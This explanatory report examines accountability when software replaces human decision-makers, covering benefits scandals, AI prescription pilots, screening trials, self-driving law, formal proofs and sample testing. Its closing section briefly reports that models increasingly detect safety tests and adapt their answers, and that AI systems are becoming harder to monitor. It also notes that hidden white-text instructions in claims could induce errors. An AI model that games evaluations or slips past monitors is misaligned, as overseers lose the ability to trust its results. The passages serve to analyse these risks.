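### Officials and the Dutch childcare benefits

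Officials took the decisions in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, but it is often described as a failure of software. For example, Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025) write in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* that risk-scoring algorithms falsely labelled thousands of families as fraudsters, which leaves out the officials' role.

The tax administration paid parents the childcare allowance in advance and checked later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 a risk model scored applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials were not told why the model had given a high score. Separately, fraud teams investigated childcare agencies and sometimes stopped payments to all of an agency's customers. If parents could not document every cost, or had not paid their full share, officials usually reclaimed the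 allowance for the whole year. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove a payment of €300 might have to return all €10,000.

Tens of thousands of families got into debt in this way. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, out of just under 70,000 who had applied for redress. These figures cover only people who came forward, so they don't give an error rate. There is also no reliable figure for how often officials cleared someone the model had flagged.

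The risk model made the harm more unequal. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax administration had used applicants' nationality in the model unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, and later fined the administration €2.75 million. But even a perfectly fair model would have sent families to officials who reclaimed a year's allowance over a small gap in the paperwork. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld this all-or-nothing practice for years, until October 2019. Officials made the decisions and judges often upheld them, but nothing required the amount reclaimed to be proportionate to the mistake.

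An in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, warned in March 2017 that the tax administration had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families that August, and journalists, two members of parliament and the parents' lawyer kept pressing the issue. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law and blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election, and the prime minister returned to office afterwards. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the tax administration.

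### Polish clerks who could change the category

In 2014 Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk at the local labour office interviewed each person and entered answers to 24 questions about matters such as age, education, disability and willingness to work. The software converted the answers into points and assigned a profile, which determined what help the office could offer. People in the third profile, whom the system treated as furthest from employment, could get very little help. By law, the system covered everyone who registered as unemployed, about 1.8 million people at the end of 2014.

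The clerk had met the person and could change the profile. In a 2015 report, the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon cited official figures showing that clerks changed it in 0.58 percent of cases. The group attributed the low rate to lack of time, fear of having to justify the change to a superior, and belief in the software's objectivity.

We can't tell whether that was too rarely, because there was no agreed way to establish which profile was right. But the override rate limits how many errors the clerks could have corrected. If 10 percent of profiles were wrong, clerks corrected at most about one wrong profile in 17, even if every change they made was an improvement.

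Unemployed people had no proper appeal against their profile. Panoptykon went to court to obtain the scoring rules, and Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in a statute what data the offices could collect for profiling, instead of leaving this to a ministerial regulation. The government abolished profiling in 2019. No official seems to have faced personal consequences.

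### What the human added

| System | What humans did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Applied the rule by hand at first, then almost nothing | A lawful rule, evidence of actual income and a person to contact |
| MiDAS | Nothing in most cases, something in the rest | A finding of intent, effective notice and any test of the results |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Examined flagged files and reclaimed the money | Proportionate decisions and a lawful way of selecting files |
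| Polish profiling | Interviewed the person and could change the profile | A statutory basis, a standard for the right profile and an appeal |

Human participation did not ensure good decisions in any of the four systems. This fits the laboratory evidence on reviewers, but the reasons differ from those in the experiments. Dutch officials, and Australian staff in the manual phase, were mainly applying a harsh or unlawful rule that their superiors had chosen, rather than deferring to a machine. Better training against automation bias would not have helped them much, because officials who carefully followed instructions would still have applied the rule.

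Removing the human did cause harm of its own in Australia and Michigan, because people lost the chance to tell someone that the facts were wrong, for example that a job had ended in December. A phone line staffed by people who could suspend a debt would have given them that chance without an official signing each decision. The Royal Commission's recommendations on automation similarly include a clear path to review, plain explanations, published rules and a body to audit automated systems, but do not require an official to approve each decision.

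Officials can also notice that a whole scheme is wrong, and full automation would remove their warnings. The Australian Public Service Commission says that frontline staff and junior officers properly raised concerns about Robodebt and that their seniors did not listen. Palmen had much the same experience in the Netherlands. Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials protect the state by questioning instructions, but this protection also depends on somebody with power acting on what they report.

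Germany's statutory limits on automation would not have been enough to stop Robodebt either. Whether someone was overpaid has only one correct answer, so section 35a would have let a parliament permit automation, perhaps without knowing that the software averaged incomes. Austria's test phase and continuing checks come closer to what would have prevented Robodebt, but only if the checkers work out the right answers from the statute.

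### Checking a long written summary

All four systems produced short outputs, such as a debt, a fraud finding, a risk score or a profile. Public bodies now also use language models to write summaries and analyses, which are harder to review. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue this for policing. They say that an officer using an older scoring tool adds context that the tool lacked and decides what to do. A language model that summarises a case file does the officer's own analytical work. To find an error in the summary, the officer must already know the correct analysis or redo the work that the software was supposed to save.

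Relins and Birks conclude that an organisation cannot have both the full saving and a meaningful review. They offer no experiment to show this, and it seems too strong as a general claim. Suppose a model condenses a 300-page file into 20 statements, each with a page reference. At two minutes per statement, an officer can check them all in 40 minutes, whereas reading the file at two minutes a page would take ten hours. But checking the statements finds only false ones. If the summary omits a witness on page 212 who supports the suspect's alibi, none of the 20 references points to that page, and the officer will probably discover the omission only by reading the file. The argument is therefore strongest for omissions, which can matter as much as errors when a supervisor uses the summary to decide whether to pursue a case.

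Output requirements face the same difficulty. Relins and Birks point out that a long text can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, so there is no single correct answer to score it against. They recommend that police forces prefer narrow tools where these suffice, and pause operational use of general-purpose models until there are methods for evaluating them on specific police tasks. A force could begin by having officers independently summarise a random sample of files, then counting the important facts that the model left out. People would still have to agree on which facts are important, but only for the sample.

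### Why inquiries give no failure rate

Governments set up inquiries into systems that have failed, so these four cases can't show what share of automated systems fail, or whether systems with human sign-off fail less often than systems without it. Inquiries are also more likely when one rule harms many people at once. If 500 officials each make different mistakes, the total harm could be as large, but it may never look like a single scandal.

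These cases are better evidence of how automated systems fail than of how often they do. Robodebt alone is enough to prove that software can calculate correctly and still produce hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts, and one Polish system is enough to prove that a power to override can go almost unused. To estimate how common such failures are, researchers would need to examine a random sample from a list of automated systems that includes the ones nobody has complained about. The lists that Austrian authorities must publish could help.

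## Medicine and driving: AI licensed to act without a human decider

A medical or driving licence mainly certifies competence, whereas the officials who ran Robodebt and reclaimed Dutch childcare benefits held their power by appointment. Patients want whoever reads their scans to be good at it, and few care who appointed that person. It should therefore be easier here to substitute verified outputs for an accountable decider, since a regulator that licenses people for passing an exam could license a machine for passing a harder one. American regulators have done roughly this for an eye test and are trying it for some prescriptions. Britain has passed a law that does it for cars, and a Swedish breast-screening trial tested a more limited exchange.

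### An eye test that no doctor reads

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Early treatment prevents much of the resulting blindness, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, an AI that tests for the condition in an ordinary doctor's office. It was the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to work without a clinician also interpreting the images. Its maker now sells it as LumineticsCore, according to the review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*.

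A staff member takes four photographs of the patient's eyes. If they are clear enough, the software reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. If so, an eye specialist should examine the patient. If not, the patient should have another test in a year, and no doctor looks at the photographs.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the authorisation. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The developer froze the software beforehand, and the sites' own staff operated it after four hours of training. Expert photographers also imaged more than twice as much of each participant's retina as the software's images covered, and scanned its layers. A specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographers' images to provide the ground truth.

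The team set thresholds in advance for *sensitivity* (the share of people with the disease whom the software flags) and *specificity* (the share of people without it whom the software clears). The team discussed both thresholds with the FDA.

| | Threshold | Result | 95% confidence interval | Raw count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 173 of 198 |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 556 of 621 |

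The software's specificity clears its threshold comfortably, but its sensitivity does so less securely. The sensitivity estimate is above 85 percent, but its interval extends below 82, so the true figure could well miss the threshold. Forty participants also lacked a complete grading from the Wisconsin centre. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent. However, the 25 people it missed included none of the 16 with the most advanced form of the disease.

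Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients and 100 of them have more than mild retinopathy. At the trial's rates, the software would flag 87 of the 100 and miss 13. It would also flag 84 people without it, who would each lose an afternoon to a specialist visit. A false alarm does little harm because a human examines everyone the software flags. No human checks the all-clears, and 13 of the 829 would be wrong.

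The thresholds did not require the software to match an ophthalmologist. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes by hand reached sensitivities of 33, 34 and 73 percent against the same grading standard. The comparison is loose because those studies involved different patients. For many people, the realistic alternative to the software is no examination.

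An output requirement covers only the outputs that somebody tests. Eleven participants in the trial had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. Nobody had designed it to look for glaucoma, but a specialist examining the same eyes might have noticed the sign. The trial's figures are also less certain than their precision suggests, because the ground truth depends on the grading criteria. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review, describes a Dutch study where the system's sensitivity was 91 percent under one set of criteria and 68 percent under another.

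*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer assumes contractual liability for IDx-DR in place of the clinicians, and calls this exceptional. The arrangement is sensible because a family doctor who can't read retinal photographs can't catch the software's mistakes, and holding that doctor responsible would create one of Elish's moral crumple zones. The American Medical Association has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems must accept liability for misdiagnoses.

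But a contract between the manufacturer and the clinic mostly settles which of them pays. A patient who loses their sight after a false all-clear may still have to prove that somebody was at fault. That could be difficult, because a system with a sensitivity of 87 percent misses about one case in eight even when it works as advertised.

### Utah's staged withdrawal of the physician

IDx-DR had to pass its test before doctors could rely on it. Utah lets companies gather much of the evidence while they treat patients, and removes the physician in stages. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates a field can together suspend specific state rules for a limited time so that a company can try out an AI product.

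The company Doctronic was the first to get such relief for prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had already signed in October 2025. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the label or pill bottle, and a database of prescriptions. It then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

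Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October 2026, lets an AI issue initial prescriptions for acne. The AI uses facial photographs and structured questions, and can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. The rules exclude children, pregnant women and people with severe acne. The table lists the stages of both pilots, with Nolla's taken from *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

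| What the physician does | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before it takes effect | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Reviews each prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Reviews a sample | 5 to 10 percent a month | Weekly sample |

In the first stage, the physician can stop a wrong prescription. In the second, the physician can only phone a patient who may already have taken the medicine, which is tolerable for an acne cream but less so for a blood thinner. By the third, most patients' prescriptions get no review, and the physician mainly watches for problems across many cases.

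The state's conditions for moving between stages go beyond patient numbers. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage of a pilot like Nolla's. The company can apply to advance only if physicians agree with the AI in at least 95 percent of cases and the AI has not missed a single *hard stop*, a condition such as pregnancy that rules out treatment. Later, when only a sample is reviewed, it must cover at least 10 percent of each month's prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions daily reviews in the second stage, while the state's general description says they are weekly.

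Advancing to the next stage after a fixed number of patients is a poor rule by itself. Doctronic's original list covered about 190 medicines, from vitamins to the blood thinner apixaban. If nearly all of the first 250 renewals had been for blood pressure tablets, physicians would have learned very little about how the AI handles apixaban, yet apixaban would have advanced to the second stage with the other medicines. The office has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. It also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Even so, a mistake that the AI makes once in a thousand cases will probably not appear in the first 250.

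Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, especially if they see the AI's answer before forming their own, because automation bias then raises the agreement rate. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its AI's recommendations, but these may include poor recommendations that busy clinicians let through. The AI may also be right when it disagrees with a clinician. In a study of 500 telehealth visits that Doctronic submitted with its proposal, the AI's leading diagnosis differed from the clinician's in 19 percent of cases. Expert reviewers thought the AI had done better in about a third of those, which an agreement rate would still count against it.

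### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the system went live. In April, its members urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that renewing a prescription isn't clerical work, because a clinician has to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works. Patients who skip this reassessment, they said, can stay on the wrong treatment for years.

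The state refused a day later. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce reasoned that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal. This answers the board's worry about April but not the one about the third stage, since the pilot is designed to remove the review that made it safe.

The board's case is strongest if physicians reassess the patient at each renewal. Doctronic claims that they often renew without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks eight sets of questions might be more careful than current practice. The most important question in the dispute is how physicians in Utah handle renewals, and neither side offered data on it.

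Early results are reassuring but limited. After about three months, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents, and that the cases where physicians and the AI disagreed carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found possible vulnerabilities. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, since it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for a discussion with the board, adds that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another and that it tended to be overcautious. But physicians were still reviewing the AI's recommendations in this first stage, so the results are only weak evidence about what happens once patients and pharmacists have nobody to catch a mistake.

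The state was not deterred, and in October 2026 it announced Nolla's pilot and two others. Vaidya (2026) notes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three could end with the AI working without human review.

### The name on the prescription

Every prescription in Utah's pilots carries the name of a licensed physician, including those no physician has looked at. In its FAQ, the office describes this physician as the accountable practitioner behind each order and says the licensing standards for such professionals have not changed. But in the Doctronic agreement, the licensing authority promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient.

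So the named physician's role is nominal, and the state has waived much of the professional discipline that would normally come with it. This is fairer than disciplining someone for decisions they never saw, but it means the name does little to protect the patient. A pharmacist who sees the name might also reasonably assume that a doctor had considered the case.

The company provides the more substantial accountability. Patients can still sue under the agreement, and according to the FAQ, companies must insure themselves against malpractice by the AI or set aside their own funds, and may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of use. They must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours and return to full physician review, which is possible only if they still have enough physicians. If 20 physicians could review 2,000 prescriptions a day and the AI is issuing 30,000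 by then, returning to full review would mean stopping most of the service.

Utah also cannot waive federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal and state law technically do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's software might be a medical device that needs FDA review. If the FDA did intervene, the pilots could end however well the AI performed.

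### One radiologist instead of two

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) gave a smaller exchange a much better test. European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to a procedure with AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier examinations.

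The AI therefore took over most of the second readings, while a radiologist still decided whether to call a woman back. The number of readings fell by 44 percent, from 109,692 to 61,248. The researchers reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with double reading. The share of women with a false alarm hardly differed, at 1.5 percent with AI and 1.4 percent with double reading.

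The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. The trial did not judge AI mainly by the number of cancers found, because some would never have caused harm. The results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided beforehand that the rate with AI should be at most 20 percent higher. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial rules out an increase that large but does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

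The Swedish study compared one complete arrangement of people and software with another, and most rules on human oversight lack such a comparison. Radiologists accepted many wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, so the single reader in Sweden might also have relaxed whenever the AI gave a low score. If so, this did not cause enough missed cancers to make the new procedure clearly worse. The result applies to one AI product in one Swedish region, and other programmes would have to check whether it holds for their machines and staff.

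MASAI required at least one qualified reader instead of two and did not change who was responsible for the decision. It therefore does not support removing the radiologist altogether.

### The company as driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows cars to operate without a human driver and changes who is legally responsible for the driving. A car qualifies as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road ready to intervene immediately. Before the government authorises one, a company must take responsibility for how it drives. This *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or software developer, must be of good repute, have enough money and be capable of meeting its obligations. If the vehicle doesn't need someone inside who could take over, a separately licensed operator must oversee its journeys.

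The Act requires the transport secretary to publish safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as *careful and competent human drivers*, and for roads that are safer overall than they would be without self-driving cars. The "careful and competent" standard comes from existing traffic offences, in which a court asks whether someone's driving fell below what would be expected of such a driver. It is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But the standard is not a number, and it can't quickly be turned into one using deaths, because British roads see only roughly one death per 200 million miles driven.

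A court also applies the phrase to a single manoeuvre, whereas the Act uses it for a level of safety across all journeys. American experience shows that driverless vehicles can be safer than human drivers overall and still handle a particular manoeuvre badly. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compared 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 with human driving in the same places and found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Yet in December 2025 the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to correct software that had let some of them pass stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 such incidents. Because the vehicles share software, a mistake that a careful driver might make once recurs across the fleet wherever the same situation arises.

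### Immunity for the person inside

In some vehicles, a person must be able to take over when the system requests it. The Act calls this person the *user-in-charge* and protects them from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. If the vehicle runs a red light, the company is responsible. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts.

The death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018, shows why such a rule is needed. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been streaming a television programme and bore some of the blame, but Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that rarely needed them to intervene.

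The immunity has a limit that could bring the crumple zone back. When the vehicle issues a *transition demand*, the user has a set period to take control, after which they are responsible for the driving again. Someone who has been reading for half an hour may need a while to understand the traffic around them, so how well the immunity protects them depends on how much time regulators require manufacturers to allow.

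People injured by an automated vehicle have a simpler claim than the patient whom IDx-DR wrongly cleared. Under an earlier British law from 2018, the insurer compensates victims of a crash that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims do not have to prove that the software was defective.

The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold or falsify safety information, and senior managers can be personally liable. Honest reporting was also an issue in California in October 2023, after a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The state suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it thought the company had not properly disclosed the dragging. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis a year later.

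Enforcement can fail where the law has not named a new responsible party. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send the company a notice instead.

Britain's approach is still mostly untested. In June 2025 the government announced that it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

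### Where the responsibility went

| | What the AI decides | When errors come to light | Who answers | How a human gets involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Whether to refer the patient | At a later examination, if there is one | The manufacturer, by contract | A specialist sees everyone it flags |
| Utah pilots | Whether to renew a medicine, or which acne treatment to give | Through side effects, complaints and reviews | The company, with a physician named on the prescription | On request, or when the AI passes on the case |
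| MASAI | How many radiologists read the image | Within about two years | The radiologist and the clinic, as before | A radiologist reads every image |
| Automated Vehicles Act | How the vehicle drives | At once in a crash, less reliably otherwise | The authorised company | A user takes over, or an operator oversees the journey |

The medical tasks are all narrow. Driving is broader, although regulators can limit a vehicle to certain roads and weather. In each case, something like a right answer also emerges later, but it helps only if somebody collects it. The Swedish researchers followed up every woman, whereas a clinic that uses IDx-DR may never see a wrongly cleared patient again.

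All of these arrangements kept an accountable party. MASAI left accountability where it was, and the others moved all or most of it to a company. That may well be an improvement. On Schmitz and Bryson's account, a responsible party needs room to decide and something to lose. A developer has more room to decide than a family doctor or a passenger, since it can correct a fault in every copy of the software at once. Whether it has enough to lose depends on the size of the damages and on whether the regulator would withdraw the licence. If one company came to renew half the prescriptions in a rural county, suspending it would also hurt patients, which would make the threat less credible.

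A benefits office would find this hard to copy. A missed cancer or a crash usually becomes visible whether or not anyone complains, but a wrongful refusal can look correct for years, as many Robodebt debts did. The medical and driving regulators are also separate from the companies they license and can shut them down. A government that automates its own decisions both operates the system and decides whether it may continue, unless parliament gives someone outside the office the power to stop it.

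## What testing and proof can show about an AI's outputs

Someone with the power to stop an office's software still needs a way to find out when to do so. An output requirement is only as good as the check behind it, and some tasks are far easier to check than others. How easy a task is to check depends little on how hard it is to do. AI has recently settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades, and a computer can confirm the answers, but there is no such way to confirm that a benefits official was right to waive a €300 repayment.

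The table ranks tasks from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Task | How someone can check it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in a formal language | A program checks every step | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Applying a fixed rule to a file | An official works out the right answers for a sample | Rare errors, and facts missing from the file |
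| Predicting something that becomes known in every case | Wait and count | Rare errors, and changes since the test |
| Predicting something that becomes known only after some decisions | Wait and count where possible | Every case decided the other way |
| Making an open-ended judgement | Ask experts to grade it | Who is right when the experts disagree |

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. A small program at its core accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the axioms or from something it has already checked. Who wrote the proof doesn't matter, and its length hardly does. The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's models produced in November 2026 runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, as Aaronson notes in *The stochastic parrots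 have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 604 days to finish it.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the rows are (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. The two formulas differ only in their signs for larger tables too. With 20 rows, each has more than two quintillion terms. The determinant has a shortcut that takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows only like a fixed power of the number of rows. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut.

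Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about 2^(*c*·(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations, for some positive constant *c*. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n* but is far below the roughly 2^*n* operations of the best known method. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 instead of 4/3. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with Lean versions, which certify them well beyond what a journal would normally require.

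A machine-checked proof can fully substitute for an accountable decider. The check covers the whole output, so nobody has to ask whether the AI is usually reliable or whether a qualified mathematician supervised it. Mathematicians have started to rely on such checks. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, reports that researchers used the proof checker Lean in recent papers on the Navier–Stokes equations to claim theorems before writing them up properly. One researcher held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

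### What people still have to read

Lean guarantees only that the formal theorem follows from its axioms. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean than about translation mistakes that lead Lean to verify a different theorem from the one people had in mind.

Somebody has to read the definitions in a Lean proof of VP ≠ VNP. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that have a shortcut like the determinant's, and VNP is a class that includes the permanent. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that a calculation may reuse its intermediate results any number of times. If the Lean definition accidentally allowed only one use of each result, a correct proof would still pass Lean's check, but it would prove a weaker theorem, because the permanent might be hard to compute under that restriction and easy without it.

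Other mistakes would show up without anyone looking for them. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. If whoever wrote the formal statement about the permanent forgot to exclude this kind of arithmetic, the statement would be false, and no proof of it could pass the checker. The checker therefore protects very well against false statements, but it can't detect when a true statement differs from the one intended.

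A proof can also rest on extra assumptions. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* describes itself as a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP, meaning that computers can quickly check the solutions to some problems that they can't quickly solve. It leaves no steps unproved but adds two axioms, which it describes as classical results. Arthanari's *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP* (2026) claims the opposite, and Lean accepts that proof too. Unless Lean is broken, at least one of these projects must assume something false or prove something other than what its title states. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) still described P versus NP as an open problem on 3 December.

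Checking the statement and the axioms is still much less work than checking the proof. If they take up 300 lines, an expert can probably read them in a day or two, even if the proof runs to millions of lines. Gasarch mentions three critics who argue that a Lean formalisation did not correspond to the proof in ordinary language. Such a mismatch matters mainly if it is in the statement, because the Lean proof is then of a different theorem from the one in the paper. If only the steps differ, the theorem still holds, though the paper explains it badly.

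The reader also has to know what a true theorem implies. Fortnow explains that VP ≠ VNP, despite its resemblance to P ≠ NP, doesn't imply even a weaker separation for ordinary computation. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP rose only from 95 to 96 percent.

A result can also have a certificate without anyone understanding it. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on 6 October 2026, some of them with Lean certificates. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that, a day later, no human seemed to have understood more than a few of the proofs, if any. Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof, but a claimant who gets a correct refusal still needs reasons they can follow.

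A benefits office could use formal proof for part of its work. If a program applies fixed rules, an engineer can prove that it refuses a claim exactly when the recorded income is above €1,200. The proof would cover every possible claim, including rare ones that no sample would contain. But it would assume that the recorded income is right and that the formal rule matches the statute. For example, an engineer could have proved that Robodebt's software correctly divided annual income by 26, but not that the law allowed debts to be calculated from that average.

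Nobody can write such a specification for a language model that reads letters to find out whether a family is in hardship. The office could still use a language model to extract the income from the payslips and a program proved correct to compare it with the ceiling. It would then have to test only the extraction.

### The rule of three

Testing on a sample is much weaker than proof, because it covers only the cases in the sample. Suppose an office checks *n* randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean run, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 percent:

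(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n*·ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small error rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result is called the *rule of three*. If a system has no failures in *n* independent cases, its error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Five hundred cases without a failure therefore show only that the rate is below 0.6 percent. Utah's first pilot began with 250 prescriptions, and even a perfect record on those would have shown only that the rate was below 1.2 percent.

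| Limit on the error rate | Cases needed if none is wrong | Cases needed if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 240 |
| 0.6% | 500 | 790 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

If an official needs 20 minutes to work out the right answer to a claim, 500 claims take one person about a month. Thirty thousand claims, nearly a third of the 100,000 that the benefits office receives, take 10,000 hours, or about six officials for a year. At that point the office is close to having its officials take part in deciding claims again.

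The 95 percent means that software with an error rate right at the limit would make no errors in the test only one time in 20, not that the software has a 95 percent chance of being good enough. If a supplier submitted 20 systems that each got 0.6 percent of claims wrong, on average one of them would pass a test of 500 claims.

Good software can also fail a test that allows no errors. A system that errs once in 20,000 cases has half the error rate that a limit of 1 in 10,000 permits, but it would make at least one error in 30,000 cases nearly four times out of five. A fairer test uses a larger sample and allows a few errors. For the 2 percent limit, an office could check 1,000 claims and accept up to 12 errors. Software with a true error rate of 2 percent would then pass less than one time in 20, and software with a rate of 1 percent would pass about four times in five.

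### When a clean sample misleads

The rule of three assumes that the tested cases are a random sample of the cases the system will decide. It also assumes the cases are independent, so 500 nearly identical claims from people who each have one employer and one monthly payslip provide much less evidence than 500 varied claims.

An overall result can also reveal very little about a small group. If 4 percent of claimants are self-employed, a random sample of 500 contains about 20 of them. If all 20 cases are free of errors, the office can conclude only that the error rate for the self-employed is below about 14 percent. To establish the same 0.6 percent limit for them as for claimants overall, it would need 500 error-free cases from self-employed claimants. It could draw a random sample of 12,500 claimants or, with far less work, pick 500 directly from that group. But it can only pick from a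 group that someone has thought to check, and no one may have thought of people who changed their name during the year or were paid in a foreign currency.

Test results also go out of date when parliament changes the statute, economic conditions change or the supplier updates the model. If the supplier updates the model every three months, the benefits office receives 25,000 claims between updates, too few to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000 even if it checks every one. It could instead test each version on old claims, as long as those claims still resemble the new ones and the developer hasn't trained the model on them.

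People also adapt to the system. A random sample of last year's claims contains few with instructions hidden in white text, but once one claimant discovers that this works, thousands may copy it. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 on ordinary claims doesn't offer much protection if anyone who wants an error can produce one. OpenAI also says that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that detects a test may give the answers its testers expect, so its results are a less reliable guide to how it will behave in real use. Systems in use are also getting harder to monitor, because several of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehavior are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's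 AI Security Institute.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

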